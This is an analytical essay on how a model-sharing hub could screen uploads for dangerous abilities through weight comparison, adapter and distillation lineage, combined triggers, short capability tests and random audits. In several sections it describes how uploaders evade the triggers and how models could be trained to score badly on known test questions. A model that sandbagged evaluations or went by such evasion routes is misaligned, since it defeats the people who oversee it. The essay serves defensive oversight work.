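Ignoring a flagged parent whose share of the merge falls below a limit, such as 20%, would make sense if ability rose steadily with share, and sometimes it does. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged Qwen2.5 models adapted for mathematics and code with a general chat version, and the merges typically performed between their two parents. Klagges and colleagues also found that reasoning improved smoothly as they took more from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and less from DeepSeek-V3-0324.

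But one trait changed abruptly with R1's share of the merge. R1 marks the end of its reasoning with a special tag, which V3-0324 doesn't produce. Merges with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually produced the tag, and those with less generally didn't. A reviewer who tested a merge with a share of 0.49 would have learned little about whether one with a share of 0.51 produced the tag.

It also matters which weights come from the flagged parent. Klagges and colleagues made another model, R1T-Chimera, by taking only the routed experts (those selected separately for each token) from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. It reasoned about as well as R1 with roughly 40% fewer output tokens. Judging by the published parameter counts, the routed experts hold about 97% of the weights, so replacing the other 3% was enough to make the answers much shorter.

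A model that makes up a small share of a merge can still pass on an ability. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) describes a merging method that keeps as little as 1% of the parameters for each task. *DisTaC* (2025) reports that scaling down the task vectors of an image-recognition model often left accuracy on eight tasks the same or slightly higher. These were ordinary tasks, and a dangerous ability might need more of the weights, but neither result supports ignoring a share of 10%.

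A merge can also inherit very little from any of its parents. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) combined randomly chosen fine-tunes and found that their weight changes largely cancelled out when averaged. The average of ten unrelated changes of equal size is about a third as large as each one, so the merged model stays close to the base model.

Other measurements of the weights don't seem to predict the outcome any better. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares six measures across 39 pairs of specialised models. Measures of the parents' weights didn't track how much accuracy a merge lost, but the number of confident disagreements between the parents on the same questions did. With only 39 pairs, the differences between individual measures weren't statistically significant.

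I would therefore use the share only as evidence of descent and set the limit as low as the measurement allows. Bin Adil and Aamir's largest error was 0.011 for a whole model and 0.048 for the attention tensors of a single layer, so 5% seems a reasonable starting point until somebody measures how often harmless merges exceed it. The hub should apply the limit to each layer as well as to the average. If a merge took one of its 32 layers entirely from a flagged model, the average would be only about 3%, below the limit, and with two layers it would be about 6%. *Darwin Family* (2026) gives every tensor its own ratio, so such a merge has no single share. The hub has to leave out layers where the parents are nearly identical, because the shares for those layers are meaningless.

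A low limit should be manageable, because the 547 merges that 10a Labs found among models without safety training amount to fewer than one a day. The hub would test the merged model itself, which would show what it inherited.

### Adapters

The common adapter design with two thin grids is known as LoRA. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) gives the formula:

W′ = W + AB

W is a tensor of the base model, which stays unchanged, A and B are the two matrices in the adapter file, and W′ is the tensor the user runs. An adapter file can't be meaningfully compared with a full model because it doesn't contain W. But the product AB is already a task vector, so the hub can compare it directly with the changes in a flagged fine-tune of the same base.

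The comparison has to use the product of A and B rather than the two grids themselves, because doubling every number in A and halving every number in B produces a different file with exactly the same effect. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) handles this by converting each adapter to a standard form that is the same for all equivalent pairs of grids.

An adapter's file size does not indicate what it can do. For Qwen2.5-7B, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives about 2.5 million trained parameters for the narrowest ordinary adapter and 81 million for one 32 times as wide. A more compact design, LoRA-XS, needs as few as 196, one for each tensor it changes, and *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* introduces a design that can work with a single trained parameter. A minimum size for review would exempt such adapters.

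To test an adapter, the hub has to identify its base model. The uploader may have declared it, and the shapes of the adapter's weight tensors narrow the choice. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes programs meant to infer an image adapter's subject from its weights. There is a separate program for each base model because the models differ in layer count and in the width of some layers. However, versions of one model often have the same shapes, and the most compact adapters may not show the base model's width.

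Names can mislead too. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes a search of Hugging Face for adapters for particular base models, with a random sample of 40 per family. Of those that loaded, 66% were made for a different base from the one specified. Most of these may work well with another version, so the figure reflects the weakness of searching by name more than mistakes by uploaders. Another 18% contained almost no change. An adapter can inherit the base model's verdict if its product AB is exactly zero, as it is before training starts, but the hub should still test an adapter whose product is merely small.

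If the metadata is missing, a hub may be able to identify an adapter's base model from its weights. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) compares the matrix products of adapters made for different base models and uses the patterns to work out which base an adapter belongs to. Unlike some other methods, this doesn't require the adapter's maker to embed a hidden mark in the file. A hub could also test the adapter on each base model with matching weight shapes, since an adapter usually does badly on the wrong one.

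Once the hub knows the base, it can add AB to a stored copy and review the result like any other fine-tune. Before that, the adapter alone might give a hint of what it was trained on. Han and colleagues report strong results in predicting an adapter's attributes and performance without running the base, and *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) investigates whether a program can recognise the field an adapter's training data came from, even for datasets it has never seen. Recognising the field could help identify chatbot adapters trained on virology papers, which a domain trigger can miss. Such predictions are better suited to deciding which adapters to test first than to clearing any of them.

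### Models assembled after download

A user can download a base model from one account and an adapter from another, and the software combines them in memory, so the hub may never receive the model that the user runs. No hub could review every possible combination. Ten adapters for the same base can be combined in 1,013 ways using two or more at a time, before counting different strengths, and people can merge full models at home just as easily.

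The hub can review each adapter with its declared base. It should also test the adapter with a version of that base that doesn't refuse requests, if one is available, because users can make the same substitution. A clearance covers only the combinations that reviewers tested. If reviewers find that an adapter adds a dangerous ability, the hub can restrict the adapter regardless of which base people planned to use it with.

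The hub can't test an adapter for a restricted model without that model's weights. But somebody needed access to those weights to train the adapter, so the upload may be the first sign of a leak. The hub should hold the adapter and ask the model's owner to check whether it fits.

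## Distilled models and comparison by behaviour

Someone who wants a restricted model's abilities may not need its weights. The public can query many closed models, and a developer can train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. The student can start from weights unrelated to the teacher's, and comparing the two weight files then shows no connection.

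### How ability passes without weights

The simplest way to distil a model is to send it thousands of prompts, save its answers, and train the student on them like any other text. If the developer can also see the probability that the teacher gives each possible next token, the student can learn to match those probabilities. Thakur and Khoury trained students this way to test their residual signature. Half of the training signal came from ordinary text and half from the gap between the two models' probabilities, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

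KL = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

Each p is the teacher's probability for a token, and each q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is then 0.085, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. The formula doesn't involve either model's weights, so the student can have a different size, design and random starting weights. The residual signature therefore showed no link between these students and their teachers.

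Developers can also start from an existing open model, which takes less training. DeepSeek did this when it trained Qwen models on answers from its reasoning model R1. A weight scan would correctly match such a student to Qwen and find no trace of R1. If a hub had flagged R1 but not Qwen, the descent trigger wouldn't fire.

Hugging Face's lineage record also leaves out a distilled model's teacher, because distillation isn't one of the relations it covers. An uploader may put the teacher's name in the model's name, as DeepSeek did with "R1-Distill", or list a dataset of the teacher's answers. A hub could add a field for the teacher, but uploaders could leave it blank as easily as they leave out a parent model.

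Distillation is also weaker evidence of a particular danger than descent. A fine-tune starts with everything in its parent's weights, whereas a student learns mainly from the answers its developer collected. If those answers were all translations, the student probably learned little about hacking, even if its teacher is good at it. But a developer who wants the student to be able to hack can collect answers about hacking.

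### Comparing activations

If the weights don't show a connection, a hub can run both models and compare what happens. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare activations, the numbers that a model's layers produce while it processes an input. The method works as follows:

1. Run both models on the same 200 inputs and record the activations at one layer, usually the 18th.
2. For each model, make a table with 200 rows and 200 columns that records how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs.
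3. Centre the tables by subtracting averages, and calculate the cosine similarity between them.

The result is called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The models can have different widths, because both tables are 200 by 200 however many hidden units the layer has. Reordering the units doesn't change the result. Suppose a layer with two units produces (1, 0) for one input and (−1, −1) for another. The table entry for this pair is 1 × (−1) + 0 × (−1) = −1. Swapping the units gives 0 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) = −1.

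Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama-2-7B. Across all layers, models derived from it had an average similarity score of 0.96, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. Llemma, a derivative trained on another 700 billion tokens, scored 0.996, while the cosine similarity of the weights was 0.01. The method also recognised versions with up to 90% of their parameters removed. Fine-tuning a model specifically to change its activations ruined its general abilities.

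A hub could use this for uploads that a weight scan can't settle, such as models with missing layers. It might also suit restricted models, because the owner could compute the table privately and send the hub only its roughly 20,000 distinct numbers, which would not reveal the model's weights or width.

These results are about shared weights, though. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing for a teacher model when they tested FuseLLM, which its developers started from Llama-2-7B and trained to match the combined output probabilities of Llama-2, OpenLLaMA and MPT. FuseLLM scored 0.9996 with Llama-2, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT. Zhang and colleagues count all three as successful identifications.

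The last two scores don't support that conclusion. Since CKA is a cosine, two models that score 0.9996 with each other must have nearly the same score with any third model. If every comparison used the same inputs and layer, Llama-2 must score between 0.65 and 0.69 with OpenLLaMA and between 0.60 and 0.64 with MPT, even though it learned from neither. FuseLLM's scores could therefore come entirely from its starting weights.

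Zhang and colleagues also report scores of 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991 for FuseChat, a similar model with larger teachers. The same table gives exactly these figures for three pruned Llama models. This looks like a copying error, so the FuseChat scores are not good evidence either.

### Comparing answers

Other methods need only the text that a model produces, so they also work on closed models. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a measure of genetic distance from biology and used it to draw family trees of 111 open and 45 closed models. The measure compares how often two models continue the same prompt with the same token:

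distance = −ln[Σpq / √(Σp² × Σq²)]

Suppose one model continues a prompt with "blue" 80% of the time and "clear" 20%, and another continues it with "blue" 60% of the time and "clear" 40%. The fraction in brackets is 0.56 / 0.595 = 0.94, so the distance is 0.06. The distance is infinite for models that never give the same continuation.

The trees captured known relationships reasonably well, and the distances predicted scores on standard benchmarks. But like most similarity scores, the distance can't show which model came first. The trees also place every model at the tip of a branch, even if other models in the tree descend from it.

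In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare models by the meaning of their whole answers. They give each model 600 prompts from six public test sets, and a separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They join the lists and compress them into 128 numbers, the model's "DNA". They then train a classifier on known pairs to tell related models from unrelated ones.

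The study collected 305 models and took 83 related pairs from Hugging Face's declared links, then added 83 random pairs that were assumed to be unrelated. In the main comparison, the best version of its method reached an AUC of 0.992, compared with 0.788 for PhyloLM. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

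The same version would still give a hub many false matches. It found 98% of related pairs with a precision of about 90%. The test had equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs, so the version must have wrongly matched roughly 10% of the unrelated ones. A hub comparing 1,000 unrelated language models with a single flagged model would get about 100 false matches. When the researchers left out the special formatting that chatbots expect around a prompt, another version reached an AUC of 0.994 and a precision of about 94%, which would still mean about 60 false matches. Each test used only about 33 pairs, so the true rate could be quite different.

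Wu and colleagues argue that many of these errors are real relationships that nobody declared, and list 15 examples. Nine are pairs of models from the Qwen developers, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. The models in each pair may well share training data, but they differ in size, so one is hardly a fine-tune of the other. The other six link models from different organisations. One pairs Falcon-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and it isn't clear what connects them.

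The method worked just as well even when the prompts were strings of random words. It must therefore rely largely on general writing style, and two models can have a similar style without sharing a dangerous ability.

### Rebuilding a family tree from probabilities

In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) try to infer which model was fine-tuned from which without reading the weights. They give a model a question and an answer and record the answer's log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns the answer a higher probability. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the log-likelihood of that task's training examples, and models later fine-tuned from it tend to inherit the increase.

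For each ordered pair of models, their main method, TRACE-Edge, calculates the average change on each task from the first model to the second. It then scores the first model as a possible parent:

score = largest change − max(second-largest change, size of the most negative change)

A true parent should differ from its child on only one task. Suppose a base model has an average log-likelihood of −2 on each of mathematics, summaries and translation. Fine-tuning it on mathematics produces model G, whose average on that task is −1.2. Fine-tuning G on translation produces model C, whose average on translation is −1.5.

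| Possible parent → child | Mathematics | Summaries | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G → C | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Base → C | +0.8 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| C → G | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

G is therefore the best candidate for C's parent. The program scores every pair this way and picks the tree with the highest total.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each from three base models. With the actual training examples, TRACE-Edge identified the right parent 74% of the time. With fresh examples of the same tasks, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 51% for a simpler method based on how often models' outputs disagree. Calling every model a direct child of the base would have been right 32% of the time.

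The method also needs a list of every task used for fine-tuning and a complete set of the models in the family. A hub rarely has either. In the same experiments, the distance between weights recovered every link, though not its direction, so a hub that holds the files has little reason to use log-likelihoods instead. The method suits a customer who can reach a model only through a company's servers. It covers fine-tunes but not merges or distilled models.

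### Similar behaviour and shared origin

These methods answer different questions, and none of the results above shows that a method can pick out a student's teacher.

| Method | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | Activations of both models on about 200 inputs | Do the models share weights? |
| PhyloLM | Sampled text from both models | Do the models continue text alike? |
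| LLM DNA | Answers to 600 prompts | Do the models answer alike? |
| TRACE-Edge | Log-likelihoods, the task list and the whole family | Which model was fine-tuned from which? |

LLM DNA trained its method on declared links between models, which don't record a distilled model's teacher. The Qwen models into which DeepSeek had distilled R1 appeared near other Qwen models on a map of the results. The study only included models of up to 70 billion parameters, which excluded R1 at 671 billion, so the map can't show whether the distilled models had moved towards their teacher.

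Identifying a model's teacher is hard partly because models trained on the same public data resemble each other anyway, a problem that Shang and colleagues also mention. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment, student models chose the same next token as their teacher 79% of the time. That was only 1.4 percentage points more often than models trained independently on the same collection of simple stories, so a test based on agreement would have had to detect that small difference. Longer distillation would presumably make the teacher's influence easier to detect.

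Thakur and Khoury also tried CKA on these small models, where its AUC was 0.86, much worse than in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In about 70 of the 504 possible comparisons between a related and an unrelated pair, CKA ranked the unrelated pair above the related one. The three distilled students could account for at most 63 of those errors, so some independently trained models must also have looked related.

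A convincing test would require training several copies of one open model, each on a different teacher model's answers to the same prompts. It would also need copies trained on human answers, to measure how often the method identifies a teacher when there is none. Even then, a correct match would be little evidence of what the developer did, because they might have used a public dataset of the chatbot's answers without ever querying the chatbot.

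### The cost of running every model

All of these methods must run the model, whereas modelDNA only reads part of its files. Wu and colleagues used a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory for each model of up to 30 billion parameters and a larger one for the rest. The 305 models took up about 20 terabytes, an average of 66 gigabytes each.

With 600 prompts and a limit of 1,024 tokens, a model produces at most about 614,000 tokens. At an assumed 1,000 tokens a second, that takes about ten minutes, so testing 3,140 uploads a day would occupy 22 or 23 graphics chips full time. Zhang and colleagues' method should take much less time, since the models only process 200 inputs, without generating answers.

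A large hub could afford the chips, but getting thousands of different model designs to run is likely to cost more, because some need unusual software or the uploader's own code, which the hub would have to run in isolation. Wu and colleagues had to leave out 11 models from an earlier study because they had disappeared or wouldn't run. Image generators and protein models would need other methods because they don't answer in text.

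Suppose somebody trains an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a restricted model's answers about hacking and uploads it under a neutral name. The upload is an ordinary size, took little added compute, and has the same vocabulary as any other Qwen model. Its declared parent is harmless, and a weight scan confirms the declaration. Comparing its answers with the restricted model's might give a hint, but only if the hub has access to the restricted model and already suspects it was the source. Once the hub has the upload running, it makes more sense to run a short test of whether the upload can hack.

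## Combining the triggers into one rule

A hub that uses several triggers can test an upload when any one of them fires, which reduces misses, or only when two or more fire, which reduces false alarms.

### Either trigger or both

Suppose trigger A misses 40% of dangerous uploads, trigger B misses 50%, and the two are independent, so an upload that gets past A is no more likely than any other to get past B. If a flag from either trigger sends an upload to review, a dangerous upload escapes only by getting past both, and the combined miss rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. If A falsely flags 1% of harmless uploads and B falsely flags 2%, together they flag 2.98%, which is the sum minus the 0.02% that both flag.

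If the hub requires both triggers to fire, false alarms fall to that 0.02%, but the rule catches only 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of dangerous uploads. The table applies this to the earlier example of 3,140 uploads a day, of which 1 in 10,000 needs review.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40% | 1% | 32 | 0.6% |
| B alone | 50% | 2% | 63 | 0.2% |
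| Either | 20% | 2.98% | 94 | 0.3% |
| Both | 70% | 0.02% | 0.7 | 13% |

Requiring both triggers gives by far the best precision, but reviewers find a dangerous model only about every 11 days. If either trigger is enough, they find one about every four days but have to handle 94 flagged models a day.

### When one uploader avoids several triggers

Triggers are rarely independent, because one person decides what goes into an upload. Someone who gives a hacking model a neutral name will probably leave the base-model field blank as well.

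Suppose 30 of every 100 dangerous uploads come from people who avoid both triggers. Of the other 70, A misses 10 and B misses 20, so their overall miss rates are still 40% and 50%. If the triggers are independent for those 70 uploads, both miss about 3 of them (70 × 10/70 × 20/70). The combined rule therefore misses about 33 in 100, instead of the 20 it would miss if the triggers were independent across all uploads. Adding a third trigger that those people also avoid can't bring the figure below 30.

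The combined miss rate can't exceed the better trigger's, which is 40% here. It can be lower than independence predicts if each trigger catches what the other misses. A hub should therefore choose triggers that fail for different reasons. Stated purpose, declared descent, declared compute and domain tags all depend on the model card, so all four fail if the card is empty.

| Trigger | Data source | Can the hub verify it? | Main miss | Cost of evasion |
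|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Weight files | Yes | Small but capable models | Pruning or retraining, and usually some ability |
| Declared training compute | Model card | Only an upper limit, from size | Fine-tunes and blank fields | None |
| Scientific domain | Vocabulary, tensor shapes, tags | Mostly, for sequence models | Chatbots fine-tuned on scientific text | None for tags; disguised files need extra software to run |
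| Stated purpose | Name, tags, model card | Only by testing the model | Neutral names | A minute, and part of the audience |
| Declared descent | Base-model field | Yes, by comparing weights | Blank fields | A minute |
| Weight comparison | Weight files | Yes | Distilled models, and parents with no stored fingerprint | Technical skill, and often some ability |

False alarms overlap too. A harmless merge with a provocative name may set off both the purpose and descent triggers, but the hub has to test it only once. Adding up the triggers' separate false-alarm rates therefore overstates how much testing the hub has to do.

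### A layered rule

One way to combine the triggers is to start with the cheapest checks and save people's time for the end:

1. A program checks the files of every upload. It counts the parameters, reads the vocabulary and tensor shapes, looks up hashes, and compares a sample of the weights with flagged models.
2. The program reads the name, tags, model card and declared parents. These can add a reason for testing the upload, but they can't cancel a reason found in the files.
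3. If there is any reason for testing, the hub runs a short automated capability test.
4. People review the models that score too high, and those the program couldn't test.

Exact copies skip the last two steps and take the original's verdict. So do quantised copies if the hub can reproduce them from the original.

Declarations can raise scrutiny but not lower it, because uploaders can write whatever they like. If the words "for defensive research only" exempted a model from testing, anyone who wanted to avoid the test would add them. A declared parent model can still speed up the weight comparison.

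The short test keeps the reviewers' workload manageable. Suppose the first two steps flag 94 models a day and miss 33% of the dangerous ones, as in the example with correlated misses, and the short test then misses 20% of the remaining dangerous models and sends 5% of the harmless ones to reviewers. Reviewers then get about 5 models a day instead of 94, and precision rises from about 0.2% to 3.5%. The overall miss rate also rises, from 33% to 46%, because a dangerous model now has to both set off a trigger and fail the test to reach reviewers.

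The hub also has to decide whether flagged models stay offline during testing. It could hold those that closely match a restricted model, because even one download of these matters, and publish the rest immediately. That would reduce the harm from false alarms, though any published model that later fails the test will already have been online for a few hours.

### What a short test can find

A short test for language models might have a few hundred tasks that a program can grade, such as finding a flaw in code or answering questions about laboratory methods. The questions should cover the relevant knowledge without sounding harmful, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for a lack of ability. The hub would also test the base model, to see whether further training added any capability.

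Small gains are hard to detect this way. If the base model answers 60% of 300 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or about 2.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4 points, so a fine-tune would have to gain about 8 points before the hub could be fairly confident that it had improved. Using 1,200 questions would halve the required gain to about 4 points, and comparing the two models question by question would reduce it further.

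A low score can also understate what a model is able to do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that fine-tuning a model on a few examples, or letting it reason in several rounds, can make it much more capable than advertised. The paper cites an experiment in which a language model trained without information on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper to read. A hub could cover that case by letting models consult documents during the test.

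No one can test every change a downloader might make. Even ordinary fine-tuning varies in its data, number of steps and other settings, and safeguards that withstand one version can fail against another. Casper and colleagues note that a model might resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning and still fail against an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. As far as they knew, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

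Uploaders could also train a model to do badly on known questions, so the hub should keep its questions private and replace them regularly. When a model passes, the hub should state on the model's page that the test found no sign of a dangerous ability, rather than that the model is safe.

### Six uploads

Suppose the hub has flagged a Qwen model that somebody fine-tuned for hacking. Three of the following invented uploads descend from it.

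If an uploader submits a quantised copy of a flagged model and names that model as the parent, the hub can quantise its own copy of the parent with the same software and settings. If the two files match, the hub applies the existing verdict within minutes. It should still run the short test on such copies occasionally, because Casper and colleagues list quantisation among the changes known to impair a model's safety.

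**An undeclared fine-tune.** The upload's name is a random string and its model card is empty. The weight scan matches it to the Qwen family. After subtracting the base model's weights, the program finds a cosine of 0.7 between this model's changes and those of the flagged model, which is too high for a harmless fine-tune of the same base. The upload goes to the short test, where it does much better than the base model on hacking tasks, so it goes on to a reviewer.

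A merged model's card lists one harmless parent. The program estimates that 30% of the merge comes from the flagged model, which is over the 5% limit, so the hub tests the merged model. It scores no higher than the base model, so the hub clears it.

A small genome model with 40 million parameters is far below any sensible size limit and has no tags. But its vocabulary consists of the four DNA letters and a few extra symbols, so the program classifies it as biological and tests its predictions on bacterial and viral sequences. The model predicts bacterial sequences well but does no better than chance on viral ones, so the hub clears it without involving a biologist.

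The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from the previous section was distilled from a restricted model's answers about hacking. No trigger fires, so the hub publishes it.

To catch this model, the hub would have to test general language models that nothing else has flagged. If 300 sufficiently large ones arrived each day (an invented figure), testing them for an hour each would take 13 machines. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would also send reviewers up to 15 more models a day, four times their previous load. A hub without enough machines or reviewers could test a random share of these models.

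For example, a company might upload a 70-billion-parameter translation model that it trained from scratch. The model would meet the size trigger but score poorly on hacking and biology tests, so the hub would clear it the same day. A general assistant of that size might well score high enough for a full review. Reviewers would then have to judge whether it gives people anything they can't already get from freely available models.

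### Files that change after the check

The owner of a repository can replace its files at any time, so a single check at upload is not enough, as a malware case from November 2026 shows. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. The number of victims is unknown, because that figure counts downloads rather than people and many users may never have set off the malware.

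Two of the five repositories changed after publication. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), their owner uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with a clean chat template, the short program that formats a conversation for the model. On 26 November the owner replaced the template with one that told users to run a command. The malware had been in the files from the start, so a thorough scan at upload could have found it. But a template check would have found nothing wrong until four days after the first upload.

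The same account had created twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as "Qwen4-27B". An empty repository passes any check, and its owner can fill it later.

These were attacks on the downloader's computer, but somebody could replace a harmless model's weights with those of a hacking model in the same way. A hub should therefore tie each verdict to one version of the files and decide what to repeat when they change:

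- If the weights change, the hub treats the new version as a new upload. Hashes of the separate tensors show this in seconds.
- If the tokenizer, configuration, template or code changes, it repeats the file checks and the short test, since these files can alter what the model does.
- If only the model card changes, it reads the card again.

The old version can stay online while the hub checks the new one, so an update causes very little disruption for a harmless uploader. The hub must also recheck older uploads when it flags another model, which is easy if it has stored their fingerprints.

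### Popular models and busy accounts

A hub can also test a model later, once people start downloading it. About 3% of public models in Erfan and colleagues' sample had more than 100 downloads. If the same share of new uploads eventually passed that mark, testing each one at that point would add about 100 tests a day, enough to occupy four to five machines if each test takes an hour. This would catch some of the models that set off no trigger at first, including popular distilled ones.

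The hub would have to check download counts often. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release that had over 200,000 downloads in a day. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it topped the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. A weekly count would have come far too late. HiddenLayer and The Hacker News both suspect that somebody inflated the numbers, but this doesn't help an uploader get past a download trigger, because it only brings the test forward.

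Popularity is a poor measure of danger, though. A hacking model that ten people download may do more harm than a chatbot with a million users, if those ten are criminals. Download counts are most useful for deciding which unflagged models to test first. The hub should add up the downloads of a model and its copies, because people often use the copies.

10a Labs found that three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies of uncensored models, and the busiest made 2,905. That account takes public requests and has had about 3,000 discussions with users. If the hub got these three accounts to agree to name the parent model of every copy, it would have a lineage record for about half the copies in the study.

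The originals come from far more people. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one uncensored model. A hub would learn little about them by watching busy accounts.

It would also miss people who spread their uploads over many accounts. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the security firm JFrog found 175 accounts with 3,501 demo pages that led visitors to malware, an average of 20 pages each. The attackers had registered most of the accounts the year before, so an old account isn't necessarily trustworthy. But they created all the pages on one day, so a hub could look for many accounts that suddenly post similar content.

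### Copies on other hubs

A hub can only screen its own uploads. Wang and colleagues found that 41% of the harmful image models in their study had copies or listings on more than one hub, and that 12% were still accessible after the original hub banned them. They also saw models move en masse from Civitai to the archive site CivArchive on 24 April 2025, one day after Civitai tightened its policy. Users moved 5,000 deepfake models to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

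By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories containing the November malware, but KIberblick still found one of the files on Ollama, another site for sharing models, with 173 downloads. The journalists didn't have to download the file to identify it, because its hash in Ollama's public listing matched the one Düzgün had published.

Hubs could do this routinely by sharing the hashes of models they have removed. Sharing hashes would take little effort and reveal nothing about the weights, but it would find only exact copies. Sharing fingerprints would also find fine-tunes, but each additional hub that holds the list makes a leak more likely. Hubs that import models from one another could import the verdicts at the same time.

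An uploader who moves to another hub still loses the audience on the first one, and casual users may not look for the model elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured how many downloads a model loses when it moves, and a hub would need that figure to judge how much its screening achieves.

### Random audits

A hub can easily count the rule's false alarms because reviewers examine every model it flags, but no one reviews the dangerous models it misses. Tests with known dangerous models show only how well the rule handles cases its designers thought of. The one direct way to estimate the miss rate is to fully review a random sample of the uploads the rule let through.

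Suppose a hub audits 3,000 such uploads and finds nothing. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged uploads could still need review, or about three misses a day at 3,140 uploads a day. The illustration assumes only 0.3 dangerous models arrive daily, so a rule that catches nearly all of them and a rule that catches none could both produce this result. Lowering the limit to 0.3 misses a day would take 30,000 audits that find nothing.

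The hub would learn more if the audits did find dangerous models. Two in 3,000 audits would suggest that the rule misses about two a day, although the true figure could be between one every four days and seven or eight a day. Reviewers could also see why no trigger had fired on those two models and improve the rule.

A hub can learn more from the same number of audits by auditing some kinds of upload more heavily. If it used all 3,000 audits on the 300 large language models a day from the earlier example and found no misses, the limit for that group would be 0.3 misses a day. But it would learn nothing about the remaining uploads, so it should keep some audits for them.

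Uploaders can't avoid a random audit by changing a name or leaving a field blank. At ten audits a day, a single upload has about a 0.3% chance of being picked. If somebody posts 300 models, there is a 62% chance that the hub will audit at least one. But 3,000 audits would take 300 days at that rate, and uploaders may have changed their habits by then. Auditing with the short test would be much faster but would count only the misses that the short test can detect.

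### What screening costs and who pays

Casper and colleagues list how to evaluate thousands of models as an open problem. They argue that coordinated testing at this scale could improve both risk management and later attempts to model risk. They want shared infrastructure that balances efficiency with thoroughness and might use lineage tools to reduce the work. They see the main obstacles as the number of models, the variety of designs, and the constant arrival of new ones.

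They also give a reason to test before release. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with users' own copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

Most of the cost of the layered rule is paying reviewers. The short tests for 94 flagged models a day would occupy four machines, but five full reviews a day would require about 35 reviewers if each review took one person a week. A small hub couldn't afford that many, though a large company could. Small hubs could reuse a large hub's verdicts on exact copies, but they would still need their own reviewers for models that appear nowhere else.

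Hugging Face is worried that tighter checks would make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part. Irene Solaiman, its head of public policy, called the platform "necessarily permissive" in an interview reported by Clubic, a French technology site, after a series of cyberattacks on AI platforms. She feared that repeated attacks could force open platforms to restrict access. They could allow only verified members to publish models, or examine developers' profiles first. Solaiman also said that not every platform can afford the monitoring that Hugging Face does.

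GitHub's Zach Steindler was more optimistic in the same report, saying that security can improve without restricting contributors. GitHub has tightened the conditions for publishing JavaScript packages and shortened the life of login tokens, while leaving the site open.

The layered rule is closer to GitHub's approach because it doesn't depend on who the uploader is. About 97% of uploads in the illustration would need only an automatic check lasting a few minutes. Delays could still hurt independent contributors more than companies, since a company can plan a release around a review, while a student with a conference deadline may not be able to. A hub could reduce this harm by promising a decision within a fixed time and publishing the model if the review runs late, unless the model's weights match those of a restricted model.

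In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) defends reviewing open models against critics who say any review is pointless because users can remove a model's safeguards and share the weights around the world within minutes. He argues that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that most users depend on sites like Hugging Face or on cloud companies, which the law can reach, so a ban would make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary users even if it didn't eliminate them. He is writing about government review of developers and admits that services outside US jurisdiction are harder to control.

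The point about safeguards is a weak objection to capability review, because the review measures what a model can do once it stops refusing. The point about copies is stronger, as the figures from Wang and colleagues show. It is strongest for already widespread models and much weaker for a new upload that nobody has downloaded.

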